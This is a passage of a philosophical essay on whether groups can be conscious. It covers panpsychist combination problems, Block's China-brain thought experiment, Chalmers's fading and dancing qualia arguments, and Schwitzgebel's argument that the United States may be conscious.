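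The palette problem is also hard for Coleman, because purple, the smell of roses and the feeling of a pinch don't seem to have any ingredients in common. He suggests that all qualities lie on one continuous scale, as colours do. He imagines a creature whose senses produce only colours, with blues for touch, reds for sight and greens for smell. It would probably believe that touch and sight had nothing in common, because it never experienced the shades in between. We may be missing intermediate qualities too. Perhaps a shark's electric sense has qualities between our colours and our tastes. The comparison makes it easier to imagine that all qualities are related, but Coleman admits that nobody has worked out what the basic ones are.

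To explain awareness, he uses the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, according to which a state is conscious when the person has the right kind of thought about being in it. There is purple in Marcel's brain, and he experiences it when his brain forms a thought that represents it. He experiences the purple together with the taste of his tea because one large thought represents both. That thought can represent only states that his nervous system connects it to, so his experience is limited to those states and cannot include a friend's sensations.

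This gives Coleman simple answers to the problems of unity and boundaries. Chalmers objects that there could be "awareness zombies", beings with the same qualities in their brains as us but no awareness of them. Coleman disagrees because he thinks being aware of a quality is just representing it in the right way. But many materialists would say the same, and many panpsychists left materialism because they didn't believe it. Unlike ordinary materialists, Coleman doesn't have to get colours and smells from matter that lacks them, but he is no better able than they are to explain how there can be a subject at all.

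### Dividing one universal subject

Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is conscious, and that smaller things, including people, depend on it. They don't have to explain how Red and Blue combine to form Marcel, because on their view red, blue and everything else already occur together in the universe's experience.

In the simplest version of cosmopsychism, each of us is the universe. Chalmers points out, in a passage reprinted in Qualia Computing's *Binding Quiddities* (2019), that there would then be only one subject and we would all have the same experiences. Most cosmopsychists therefore say that people are parts of the universal subject. They then have to explain why Marcel experiences the purple and not the rest of what the universe experiences.

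Miller argues that this is the combination problem in reverse. If a boundary separates Marcel's experience from everyone else's, the universe's experience isn't unified, so the universe isn't a subject. If there is no boundary, Marcel isn't a subject. In support, Miller cites James, who called the breach between one mind and another perhaps the greatest in nature, and held that the only breaks within a single mind are gaps in time and abrupt changes of content. Miller concludes that a cosmopsychist can't solve the problem if a panpsychist can't. Both can use the same solution, so a cosmopsychist who accepts relative unity can say that Marcel's experience of purple is unified with other people's experiences relative to the universe, but not relative to him.

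Coleman recalls another argument, which he attributes to James. Marcel sometimes wonders what a friend is thinking, but the universe can't wonder about this, because it has the friend's thoughts too. So Marcel's feeling of wonder can't be part of the universe's experience. A cosmopsychist could answer that the universe has the feeling without the ignorance that normally goes with it, though it is unclear whether that would still be the same feeling.

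Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager propose that cosmopsychists borrow an answer from philosophers who think the universe is the one basic thing, and who already have to explain how one thing can vary from place to place. Miller (2021), in *The Decombination Problem for Cosmopsychism is not the Heterogeneity Problem*, denies that this is the same problem as explaining how one mind could divide into several subjects. He seems to be right, because Marcel's view of a garden varies from place to place without dividing him into several subjects.

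Goff later proposed a compromise in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, in which subjects like us are strongly emergent, meaning they are something new, but our experiences are not. Marcel would be a new subject, while his experience of purple would come from what the universe already experiences. This removes the need to derive Marcel from the universal subject. It also gives up the hope of explaining him without a special law, a hope that had attracted followers of Nagel to panpsychism.

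### Crowds and nations

These views have very different consequences for groups of people. Goff has to say which things are bonded. In his paper on bonding, he considers the common-sense answer that particles form a subject only when they form an organism or an organism's brain. This would exclude nations. The problem is that there is no exact moment at which a sperm and an egg become an organism, so there would be moments at which it was neither true nor false that a subject existed.

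Vagueness of this kind is harmless with words like "tall", because John has an exact height and English speakers have just never decided where "tall" begins. Goff thinks panpsychists can't say the same of consciousness, because they believe we fully grasp what it is to have an experience, which leaves no slightly different precise meanings to choose between. He therefore leans towards the view that bonding is universal, and suggests that bonding might be the same thing as being related in space. On this view, a nation is a subject, and so is the collection of one person's nose, another's teeth and the planet Venus. Someone who can accept vague cases of consciousness, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson do, doesn't have to conclude that bonding is universal.

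Goff mentions another way to restrict bonding. If larger subjects are new things with new powers, their behaviour should differ from what we would predict from their parts. A nation whose behaviour follows entirely from what its citizens do would not be a subject. But the same test applies to brains, so a panpsychist who uses it must expect brains to do things nobody could predict from the behaviour of their particles.

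Roelofs's panpsychism also makes every nation a subject, which would have its citizens' toothaches and their pleasure in music. Roelofs expects its experience to be highly indeterminate, since millions of conflicting experiences would blend with little coordination between them. James's twelve men each think of one word of a sentence. On Roelofs's view, the group has all twelve thoughts because its members do. If gravity is one of the relations that unify experience, the group also has them together, which James denied. It still wouldn't understand the sentence, because the thoughts don't affect one another in the ways that understanding requires.

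Roelofs also discusses what follows if panpsychism is false. On The Brains Blog, Roelofs points out that the solar system contains conscious brains but isn't conscious in any everyday sense, so conscious parts are not enough to make a conscious whole. A group would also need the right organisation, which a nation might not have. Schwitzgebel finds panpsychism too bizarre to believe, but he gives it a small chance of being true and thinks every developed theory of consciousness has some bizarre consequence.

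Someone who believes in fusion can most easily deny that groups are conscious subjects. On this view, a nation could become a subject only if its citizens stopped being subjects, and they still have their own experiences. But the view requires a basic law under which particles in brains fuse and people in crowds don't, with no explanation of the difference.

Coleman can deny that a crowd is a subject because nothing in it represents its members' sensations the way one of Marcel's thoughts represents purple. He says that nations have no group mind in any serious sense, but his theory doesn't rule one out. If a nation had a system that represented its citizens' states closely enough, he would have to accept a national subject or explain why awareness requires a nervous system. A cosmopsychist, who already accepts a subject far larger than any nation, can deny that nations are subjects only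 if she can explain why the universe divides into people and not into countries.

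## The population of China organised like a brain

For a functionalist, whether a nation could have a mind depends on how its citizens affect one another. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a nation whose citizens interact in the way functionalism requires. He starts with a human-looking body that has no brain. A radio transmitter sends the signals from its sensory nerves to the people of China, whose government has agreed to run a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens has a two-way radio and one rule to follow. Satellites display a letter representing the current state of the whole system. One citizen's rule might be that when the letter is G and input 17 arrives, he sends output 191 to the body and changes the letter to M.

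Each citizen rarely has anything to do. But if the rules are right, the body talks, winces and drinks tea just as a particular person, say Marcel, would. If functionalism is true, the system feels pain when the body winces, whatever the citizens feel. Block thinks there is good reason to doubt that the system feels anything.

The full list of rules is a machine table, which gives an output and a next state for every combination of state and input. Block points out that a system's organisation includes what it would have done if other inputs had arrived. The nation therefore has Marcel's organisation during that hour even if most citizens never touch their radios.

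### How many people it would take

Block guessed that a billion people might be enough to reproduce a brain's organisation. Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that it would take at least 10^30,000,000, as Sayan (1987) recounts in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The required number is so large because a machine table has separate entries for each state of the whole system, and Block assigns one person to each entry. A hundred million parts that can each be on or off have about 10^30,000,000 joint states. The Churchlands argued that the example loses its intuitive force because nobody can imagine such a crowd.

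In a more manageable version of the thought experiment, the citizens play the parts of neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and China has about 1.4 billion people, so each person would have to play about 61 neurons. If a citizen takes one second to pass on a signal and a neuron takes about a millisecond, the nation runs about a thousand times slower than a brain and needs about six weeks to reproduce an hour of brain activity.

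Even that is optimistic. If each neuron receives about one signal a second from each of 5,000 others, 61 neurons receive about 305,000 signals during one second of Marcel's life. A citizen who handled one signal a second, without sleeping, would need three and a half days to get through them, and about 35 years to get through the signals for the whole hour.

Block doesn't think slowness matters. He argues that we could meet intelligent beings so slow that we could see them talking to each other only in time-lapse films, and nobody would conclude that they had no minds. The body would need equally slow surroundings to react to them in time. A functionalist could insist that timing is part of the relevant organisation. The slow nation would then lack Marcel's organisation and would no longer be a counterexample to functionalism. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller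 and colleagues, 2025) includes the idea that physical time constrains experience in its list of objections to consciousness in digital computers.

The change from table entries to neurons matters more than the delay. In a note, Block admits that intuition "seems to founder" on a system in which a billion little men each simulate one neuron, because its psychological mechanisms would be like ours. He is therefore least confident about the neuron version, which is the one that could fit into the universe.

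### Why Block doubts that the nation feels anything

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of pain. Block's Absent Qualia Argument starts from the premise that if pain is a functional state, everything in that state is in pain. The nation could be in that state, but it is doubtful that the nation would feel anything, so it is equally doubtful that pain is a functional state.

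Block knows that such intuitions are unreliable, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't seem likely to have experiences either. But we know that brains can produce experience because we have both, and we don't know this about nations. We can also explain the body's winces without assuming that the nation feels pain, because the organisers designed the system to copy Marcel's. Block concludes that functionalists must give an independent reason to believe that the nation feels pain, and he thinks they haven't.

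The point about design shows that the winces are poor evidence of pain, not that there is no pain. It also wouldn't apply to a nation that became organised like a brain by accident.

Block allows that the nation could have some mental states. If one citizen stores a sentence and another retrieves it when the system needs it, he is willing to say that the system remembers something. He thinks psychology may explain memory and belief in terms of such processes without explaining pain. The nation might then believe it had a headache while feeling nothing. Block can accept this because he doesn't think believing you are in pain guarantees that you are.

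William Lycan replied that we are looking at the nation from too close, so we see people with radios and miss the whole they form. An observer small enough to stand among the molecules of Marcel's brain would see particles bumping into each other, and would find it just as absurd that they added up to someone tasting cake. Lycan didn't think that everything that behaves like a person has a mind. He considered it absurd to attribute one to a tinfoil man controlled by scientists at MIT, because the man is largely empty inside. His version of functionalism requires the parts to have jobs that serve the system as a whole. Lycan's reply explains why the nation would seem mindless to us even if it weren't, and Block had conceded that such an explanation would weaken his argument, but the reply gives us no reason to think that the nation is conscious.

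In his 1985 article *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda imagined reaching Block's system gradually, with tiny people taking over the work of a person's neurons. It is hard to say at what stage the person's experience would end, and Cuda took this as a reason to think that neurons have no special status.

John Searle held that brains produce experience through particular causal powers, which depend on their biochemistry. A set of water pipes could be organised like a brain, but he thought it would lack those powers and so would not be conscious. He allowed that other materials might have the powers too, but not merely because they followed the same program, just as nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk.

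Searle's comparison with milk doesn't settle much, because he and the functionalists disagree about whether experience is more like milk or more like addition. Whether something is milk depends on what it is made of, but a brass adding machine really does add. Searle also never identified the causal powers he thought brains use to produce experience, so we can't check whether the nation has them.

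### What people think about conscious groups

In *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010) examined whether the intuition behind Block's argument varies between cultures. They compared how people in East Asian and Western settings ascribe mental states to groups, using minimal pairs, which are test items that differ as little as possible apart from the feature under study. Earlier work by Kashima and colleagues gave them reason to expect a difference, since it had found East Asians far more willing than Westerners to treat a group as an agent. The answers from the two settings differed significantly. They conclude that the intuition that there is nothing it is like to be a group is partly cultural, and that critics of functionalism can't simply appeal to it.

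However, ordinary groups are not much like Block's nation. Sytsma and Machery criticise an earlier study of lay opinion because it compared groups with individuals, which also differ in behaviour and organisation. Someone who denies that a company can feel pain may only mean that companies don't act as if they were in pain, whereas Block's nation does act that way, through its body. There is also evidence that people who say a company is upset usually mean that its members are. The study therefore weakens the claim that everyone finds group consciousness absurd, but it doesn't show what people in either setting would think of a billion citizens who reproduced Marcel's brain.

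### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to get past the clash of intuitions. He defends the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. A description of functional organisation gives the number of components, the possible states of each, how each component's state depends on inputs and on the earlier states of the others, and how outputs depend on the components' states. The description is fine-grained enough if it determines how the system would behave in any situation. For a brain, describing the neurons is probably enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, so the principle doesn't cover a waking person and a sleeping duplicate.

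Chalmers offers this principle as a law of nature, not a logical truth. He accepts that we can imagine a system with Marcel's organisation and no experience, but he thinks no such system could exist in our world. As Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle would be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neural tissue to have the organisation that consciousness needs.

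Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of a man's brain would feel nothing. Surgeons replace one of the man's neurons with a chip that responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron did. Then they replace its neighbour, and the two chips can communicate directly. They continue until no neurons are left. The organisation stays the same throughout, so the man's behaviour never changes. By assumption, he has rich experiences at the start and none at the end.

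If his experience vanished all at once, a single neuron, or even a few molecules within it, would make the difference between full consciousness and none. The surgeons could switch his experience off and on by swapping that neuron for its chip and back again. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because the basic laws we know don't contain such jumps.

Otherwise, his experience fades. Chalmers uses the name Joe for the man at the halfway stage and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe admires the bright red and yellow uniforms, complains about the noise and says his head is throbbing. In fact he sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. He reasons as well as anyone else, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and cannot be corrected. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that Joe's experiences haven't faded at all. If so, the silicon copy has them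 too.

Real people's experience sometimes fades, and they are sometimes wrong about what they experience, but these cases differ from Joe's. As a person falls asleep, his ability to tell colours apart fades along with his experience. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired.

Searle had described a different patient, who realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. This patient is right about his experience but can't act on it. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could support the patient's horror. The remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done without the operation, when they would have supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are horrified. This seems right, unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain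 works.

Chalmers extends the argument to Block's nation. The surgeons could replace each neuron with a tiny person, or with a person of normal size who has a radio. If the final system felt nothing, one of the intermediate systems would again be someone like Joe. The people's tasks could even be combined until one person did everything with written notes. The system would still have the experience, but that person would not, since he only helps to carry out the causal steps.

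Chalmers's argument works for the version in which citizens play the role of neurons, about which Block was already unsure. It is less clear that the argument works for Block's original version, in which each citizen handles one entry in a table of the whole system's states. No single neuron corresponds to such a citizen, so surgeons can't turn a brain into this system by replacing neurons one at a time.

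### A switch between two circuits

Fading qualia don't exclude another possibility, that the silicon copy has experiences as rich as the man's but different in kind. Perhaps it sees blue where he sees red. If so, the systems in between might see intermediate colours without being badly wrong about anything. Chalmers has a further argument for this case, which he calls dancing qualia:

1. Suppose the man sees red when he looks at an apple and his silicon copy sees blue. If we go from one to the other by replacing a tenth of the brain at a time, there must be two neighbouring systems whose experiences differ noticeably, since ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue.
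2. These neighbours differ only in one circuit, which consists of neurons in one of them and chips in the other.
3. Surgeons build the silicon circuit into the head of the first as a backup, with a switch that puts either circuit in control.
4. Flipping the switch makes the first system just like the second in every way that matters. The apple changes colour before the person's eyes, and it changes back when the switch goes back.
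5. The functional organisation is the same whichever circuit is in control. The person therefore doesn't say or judge that anything has changed, however closely she watches the apple.

Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's condition, because the change is sudden and the person is paying attention. He adds that the molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons keep working in the same way. If experience depended on such details, our own experiences of colour might be changing now without our noticing. The argument also works against a copy with no experience, because at some step between us and the copy, experience must drop noticeably from vivid to dull.

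He limits each step to a small part of the brain because replacing half of it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. He admits that the argument might not rule out very slight differences in shade or changes at the edge of attention.

Speed is another gap in the argument when it is applied to Block's nation, because a circuit of people with radios is far too slow to replace a circuit in a living brain. One would first have to slow the whole brain down, and someone who thinks experience requires roughly the brain's normal pace can reject the argument at that step. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to matter when nothing else does.

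### Whether we would notice

Both arguments assume that a rational, attentive person can tell roughly what her experience is like. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that this holds in the case of the switch. He doesn't find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the back of the brain sends the same signals to the front after the switch as before.

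Chalmers claimed that an unnoticed change in experience was very implausible, not that it was a contradiction. But all our evidence that people notice large changes in their experience comes from cases in which the workings of the brain change as well. Nobody has observed what happens when the workings stay the same and the material changes, and the person's report wouldn't tell us, because she would give the same report whether or not her experience had changed. Chalmers says that anyone who had the operation would become even more convinced that organisation determines experience, but she would become just as convinced if he were wrong.

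Critics also ask why we should trust Joe's reports. The argument is meant to persuade people who don't believe the silicon copy when it reports seeing red, and Joe's reports come from the same organisation. Chalmers answers that Joe is conscious and rational, whereas in a copy without experience there is nobody to be mistaken. His opponents can reply that neurons made the reports reliable, and that Joe has lost half of his neurons.

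Another response is to question what fading would be like. Someone who sees pale pink has a different colour experience, not less experience. Mogensen suggests that consciousness may have vague boundaries and may depend on large patterns of neural activity as wholes. If so, there might be no stage at which Joe definitely has faint experiences and false beliefs about them. Instead, for part of the series, it would be indeterminate whether he was conscious at all. This avoids a sudden jump, but Goff and others who reject vague cases of consciousness can't accept it.

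Block asked for an independent reason to believe that the nation feels something, and Chalmers provides one. Block can still reject it, since he already accepts that a system could believe it had a headache and feel nothing. But he would also have to accept that someone conscious, sane and looking straight at an apple could be similarly mistaken about their experience, which is harder to believe.

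### Whether the copy's experience is unified

If a duplicate's experience is exactly like Marcel's, it must be unified too. So the principle of organisational invariance, if true, covers unity. But Chalmers's arguments for the principle are about colours, noises and pains, and they are harder to apply to unity.

Suppose Marcel's taste and warmth occur together when the neural circuit is in control and separately when the silicon circuit is, but he keeps saying that he has both at once. It is not obvious that anybody could notice the change. To notice that the two experiences no longer occur together, someone would presumably need to have both, and after the switch nobody does. A subject with only the taste might not miss the warmth. Chalmers allows that if a switch created a new person, we shouldn't expect that person to notice anything. A defender of the principle can still say that it would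 be odd if the material affected unity and nothing else. That is reasonable for someone already convinced by the argument about colours, but it is a weaker argument than the one about the apple.

The principle also doesn't determine how many subjects a system contains. If Block's nation duplicates Marcel's brain, there is an experience like Marcel's in addition to those of the citizens, and it doesn't include their boredom or toothaches. Some philosophers deny that conscious beings could be parts of another conscious being. Another question is whether two copies of one computation would have one experience or two.

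The actual population of China doesn't duplicate anybody's brain. Its citizens communicate with each other, but not in the pattern of signals among Marcel's neurons. We can't get from his brain to the real country by a series of replacements that keeps the organisation the same, so Chalmers's principle gives us no reason to think that the country is conscious. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues from broad features that a country shares with conscious animals, and he needs a different reason to think that those features are enough for consciousness.

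## The United States as a conscious being

Schwitzgebel thinks that materialists who believe rabbits are conscious, and who would believe the same of aliens, have no good reason to deny that the United States is conscious too. Few materialists doubt that rabbits see things and feel pain, even though rabbits can't talk and aren't very clever. A conscious United States would have a stream of experience of its own, in addition to the experiences of its citizens. Schwitzgebel treats the country as a concrete thing spread over a large area, with people as some or all of its parts, and leaves open whether roads and computers are also parts of it.

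The argument appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2015. Its steps are:

1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies worked quite differently from ours.
3. Some of these aliens could have bodies scattered in space, or could consist of many small animals. They would be conscious too.
4. If clever beings of this kind can be conscious, so can beings of this kind that are only as clever as rabbits.
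5. The United States is a scattered being that processes information, pursues goals and monitors itself at least as well as a rabbit does.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

### Supersquids and antheads

Schwitzgebel thinks we have a deep prejudice against attributing minds to things with visible gaps between their parts. He calls this prejudice contiguism and invents two alien species to weaken it.

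The supersquids live in an ocean on a planet of the star Sirius. They are as intelligent as humans, and their philosophers write about dreams and emotions. Most of a supersquid's brain is distributed among its thousand tentacles, and its nerves carry light instead of slower chemical signals. A tentacle can detach and keep exchanging light signals with the head and the other tentacles, so a supersquid can send its limbs hunting across the sea while it continues to think as one animal. Light travels a kilometre in about three millionths of a second, so the distance adds very little delay.

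The supersquid example supports the claim that a being can have a single stream of experience despite gaps between its parts. When Schwitzgebel described supersquids on an 80,000 Hours podcast, the host said she would have expected a single consciousness to need central processing in something like a head. He asked her to imagine part of her brain moved to her stomach, with the connections stretched but still fast. It is hard to see why the move should affect her experience. But a supersquid is not a group, because its tentacles don't act independently and then send information back to the head.

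Schwitzgebel imagines aliens called antheads, which look like woolly mammoths and come from a planet near the star Antares. They visit Earth, learn our language from television and settle here. They think about ten times more slowly than we do, but they are excellent company, and some of them go into politics. Everyone assumes they are conscious. Schwitzgebel then explains that their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system, and the anthead's behaviour results from the way the insects affect one another. The anthead loves Shakespeare, although none of its insects knows who he was.

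If antheads are conscious, whole animals can serve the function that neurons serve in us. Schwitzgebel adds that the insects could sometimes leave through the mouth, or move to a new body, and still coordinate well enough for the anthead to remember what it was thinking on the way.

He introduces the mammoth before the insects, and the order matters. Block's readers know about the citizens with radios from the start, and many of them see no mind there. In both stories, a body behaves like a person because many individuals exchange signals. If people react differently to the two, their reactions probably depend on how the author tells the story. This weakens Block's intuition about China, but for the same reason, our willingness to accept antheads as conscious isn't strong evidence that they would be.

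Schwitzgebel has a better reason to accept them. The universe is enormous and may be infinite, so intelligent beings with bodies very different from ours probably exist somewhere. He thinks it would be strange if only those with neurons like ours had experience. An impartial visitor who compared Earth with the supersquids' planet would find no reason to attribute experience to one species and not the other.

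### From clever aliens to dull ones

The United States doesn't write books about its dreams, so Schwitzgebel also needs an example of less intelligent beings with scattered parts. He imagines squidbits, which resemble supersquids but are only as intelligent as rabbits. In *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), where he restates the argument, he argues that whatever our reason for thinking rabbits are conscious, there is a similar reason for thinking squidbits are. If we believe rabbits have experience because they behave fairly intelligently, squidbits behave just as intelligently. If we believe it because rabbits' bodies resemble ours, supersquids can believe the same of squidbits, whose bodies resemble theirs.

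Only half of this applies to the United States. It has no cleverer relative, built in the same way, that we already have reason to think conscious, so the case for its consciousness would have to rest on its intelligence alone. People who think rabbits are conscious mainly because rabbits have brains like ours can accept that squidbits are conscious because they are built like their cleverer relatives, and still deny that the United States is conscious.

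Schwitzgebel would ask these people what matters about brains. Chicken soup contains much the same chemical elements as a brain, so a materialist has to say that the brain's organisation makes the difference. Schwitzgebel thinks the United States also has the features materialists usually mention.

He also considers the objection that a country isn't an organism. He replies that materialists often allow for conscious androids, which aren't organisms either, and that people who stopped reproducing would not stop being conscious. He adds that countries do many of the things organisms do. Farmers and lorry drivers keep the other citizens fed, and soldiers defend them. Countries also reproduce by splitting, as the United States split from Britain. The first reply is enough, since nobody has shown that consciousness requires a life cycle. The argument doesn't depend on the looser comparison with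 organisms.

### Counting connections

Schwitzgebel first considers how much information passes between the parts. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, or about 10^14 in total.

The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, and a human eye has about 10^8 photoreceptors, the cells that respond to light. Multiplying these gives 3 × 10^16. Most of what Americans see results from what people have done, so he thinks it is fair to count at least one three-hundredth of this stimulation as information passing from person to person, which again gives 10^14.

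The two totals count different kinds of things. A connection in the brain links two neurons, and a signal passing through it helps determine whether the second one fires. A photoreceptor is a single cell in one person's eye. When a woman looks at a brick wall, light from it reaches millions of her photoreceptors, but that light isn't millions of messages from the bricklayer, who may have died long ago. The fraction of one three-hundredth is the value that makes the totals equal, not a measurement.

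Neighbouring photoreceptors also receive almost the same light, and only about a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain. If we count these fibres instead, the country's total falls to 10^12. This weakens Schwitzgebel's argument only slightly. He points out that a mouse has fewer than 10^8 neurons, so if mice are conscious, consciousness doesn't require 10^14 connections. At a thousand connections per neuron, a mouse would have fewer than 10^11.

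His other estimate has a similar weakness, because the total number of bits people receive doesn't measure how much they affect one another. If one American in 300 is watching internet video at a megabit per second, a million people together receive 10^12 bits per second. But if they are all watching the same football match, they all receive the same million bits each second.

Schwitzgebel agrees that a large quantity of information isn't enough for consciousness. A computer presumably wouldn't be conscious just because it downloaded 10^17 bits per second. The information also has to help the system pursue its goals, and perhaps monitor itself.

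### Goals, self-monitoring and reports

Schwitzgebel asks readers to look at the United States as a planet-sized alien might. The alien would see it expand westwards as its population grew, and invade Iraq after Saddam Hussein threatened it. Its army goes round mountains instead of crashing into them. Its spies located Osama bin Laden, and its astronomers watch for dangerous asteroids. He considers this behaviour at least as intelligent as a small mammal's.

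He also finds self-monitoring in the United States. The Pentagon keeps track of the army and of itself, and the Census Bureau counts the population. Officials can easily report some facts about the country, such as the unemployment rate and who won the last election. They can't report how many foreign spies have infiltrated the CIA, or why Elvis Presley outsells Ella Fitzgerald. Similarly, people can report some of their own mental states but not others.

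Some philosophers think that words have meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of history. Their example is Swampman, a creature that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. On their view, if he made noises that sounded like a remark about the humidity, the noises would mean nothing. Schwitzgebel answers that the United States has a long history of dealing with its surroundings and with other countries, so this view gives no reason to deny that its statements have meaning.

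However, much of the evidence that supersquids are conscious is that they describe what their emotions feel like. The United States announces its position on treaties through State Department officials, but none of its reports is about its own experience. If an official said that America was in pain, we would take him to mean that many Americans were. This doesn't show that the United States has no sensations, since rabbits don't describe theirs either. But it means that the country's ability to speak adds little to the evidence that it is conscious.

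In the book, Schwitzgebel adds a reply to people who say that all of this is really the activity of citizens. He agrees, but points out that materialists think everything a person does is really the activity of cells, and they don't conclude that people aren't conscious. This is a good reply to the claim that the country's actions are nothing but its citizens' actions. It leaves open the question, raised by David Chalmers, of whether the country's seemingly intelligent behaviour comes mostly from the citizens' own intelligence.

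### Four objections

The philosopher Andy Clark argued in 2009 that consciousness depends on brain regions acting in precise synchrony and exchanging a great deal of information. Americans exchange information much too slowly for that. Schwitzgebel replies that Clark may be right about animals on Earth, but that a general theory of consciousness has to cover aliens too. He sees no principled reason to deny that aliens could be conscious if they behaved as we do but their brains did one thing at a time, very fast. He says the same of an enormous alien if the parts of its mind took hours to exchange signals.

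A requirement of close coordination need not be arbitrary. Someone who cares about unity might suggest that Marcel tastes his tea and feels its warmth together because the parts of his brain affect one another many times within that moment. A country's parts might never be as closely connected, even at its own slower pace. The requirement would then allow for slow aliens, whose moments could last for days, but might still exclude the United States. This is only a suggestion, and nobody knows how long one of the country's moments would be.

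The other three objections come from philosophers who corresponded with Schwitzgebel. Fred Dretske argued that a conscious being must have natural representations, whereas the representations of the United States depend on the minds of others. A column of mercury represents the temperature only because people use it as a thermometer, and calling it a thermometer doesn't make it conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that the people who use a thermometer are outside it, but citizens are parts of the country. He argues that even if the insects in an anthead had purposes of their own, the anthead's opinion of Shakespeare would still be its own. The distinction between users and parts is sensible, and Dretske's examples concern only users. François Kammerer later defended a related restriction. Schwitzgebel rejects it in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, partly because he finds it ad hoc.

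Daniel Dennett thought that calling the United States conscious was more misleading than false. In his view, its behaviour is poor compared with ours and its organisation is very different, so the word would encourage us to imagine it as a large person. Schwitzgebel denies that its behaviour is poor, since the country does more than any one person. He also thinks we can avoid the misleading comparison. If the United States is angry, blood doesn't rush to its head, but it can denounce another country and impose an embargo. Defenders of its consciousness don't have to say what imposing an embargo feels like. That answers the worry about misleading people, but it leaves the claim with very little content, because we would be attributing experience to the country without being able to say anything about what that experience was like.

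Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities might come mostly from the abilities of its citizens and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with an anthead that has two small people in its hump instead of ten million insects. The two people talk to each other and steer the body. The anthead behaves intelligently only because they are intelligent, and it seems reasonable to deny that it has a mind besides theirs.

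He replies that it is risky to assume the United States has no complex abilities that come mainly from relations between people. Even if it had none, he doubts this would matter, because much of the work in an ordinary mind takes place in subsystems. A rabbit's visual system, for example, may recognise a snake and then pass the result to the rest of the brain. Global workspace theory describes human minds in a similar way. He adds that the two people in the hump exchange little information, whereas 300 million Americans exchange a huge amount.

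This is the weakest of his four replies. No cell in a rabbit's visual system can recognise a snake, so the rabbit's ability to do so must come from the way the cells affect one another. The ability to see a mountain and go round it also comes from relations between cells, but those cells are inside one soldier's head. Much of Schwitzgebel's evidence is similar, since one person can recognise a photograph of bin Laden's house or write a statement about Iran's nuclear programme. Such examples show that there is intelligence in the United States, but not that the organisation responsible for it extends across the country.

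He would need to rely on things that no single citizen could do. He mentions one when he says that the alien would see the country touch the Moon. No one person could have designed and built the rockets, but the engineers who did it together were each highly intelligent, and it is unclear how much of their success came from their relations with one another. Chalmers's suggestion doesn't prove that the United States has no experience, but it does mean that we can't treat the country's intelligence as the same kind of evidence as a rabbit's.

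### Ways out

Schwitzgebel considers three views, more conservative than his own, that would let a materialist avoid his conclusion. One is eliminativism, which he understands as the view that nobody is conscious because the idea of consciousness is confused. He replies that if people and rabbits have something instead of consciousness, the United States has it too. He also thinks that denying that anyone has experience is at least as bizarre as believing that a country does.

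Another view is that consciousness is very rare, for instance because it requires language. Dogs and human infants would then have no experience, which few people will accept. The United States might also meet the language requirement, since its officials issue threats and statements on its behalf and other countries respond to them.

The last is that consciousness requires neurons, connected to one another as they are in a brain. The United States contains about 3 × 10^19 neurons, but they are in separate heads. Searle allows that other materials might also support consciousness, so Schwitzgebel asks which feature of neurons matters. He says the only well-developed answers are features like complex information processing and self-monitoring, and he thinks the United States has these.

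A materialist could answer that she doubts a country is conscious, even though she doesn't yet know what feature it lacks. Long before physicists could explain why iron is magnetic, people could reasonably doubt that a wooden bar of the same shape would attract nails. But if she reasons this way, she should also be unsure whether supersquids are conscious, since they have no neurons like ours.

A materialist could also adopt a rule that conscious beings can't have other conscious beings as parts. Hilary Putnam and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi have both proposed such rules, and Schwitzgebel thinks neither has defended his well.

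### A modest conclusion

Schwitzgebel says he isn't sure whether he has given a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a good theory that excludes it, a reason to distrust general theories of consciousness altogether, or some mix of these. When he announced the draft in *New Paper in Draft*, Schwitzgebel (2012) also left open the possibility of rejecting materialism.

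Even "probably" is a strong word for the conclusion of an argument with this many steps. If each of the first five steps is 85 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 44 per cent. The United States could still be conscious if one of them were false, but then the argument wouldn't be a reason to think so.

He wanted to apply particular theories of consciousness to the country, but found that few of them cover groups or say enough about beings without brains like ours. He tried four, by Dretske, Dennett, Tononi and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, and thought that each, on its most natural reading, implied that the United States is conscious. All four men disagreed that their theories implied this.

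In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel makes the argument part of a larger one, that every general theory of consciousness is bizarre, and dubious in that the evidence doesn't compel us to accept it over its rivals. A materialist who denies that the United States is conscious must accept something else that sounds just as odd, and so must anyone who abandons materialism. He now lists four possible reactions: accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a better materialist theory, or give up theorising about such questions. He calls his own position an "indecisive superposition" of the first three, and he dislikes the fourth.

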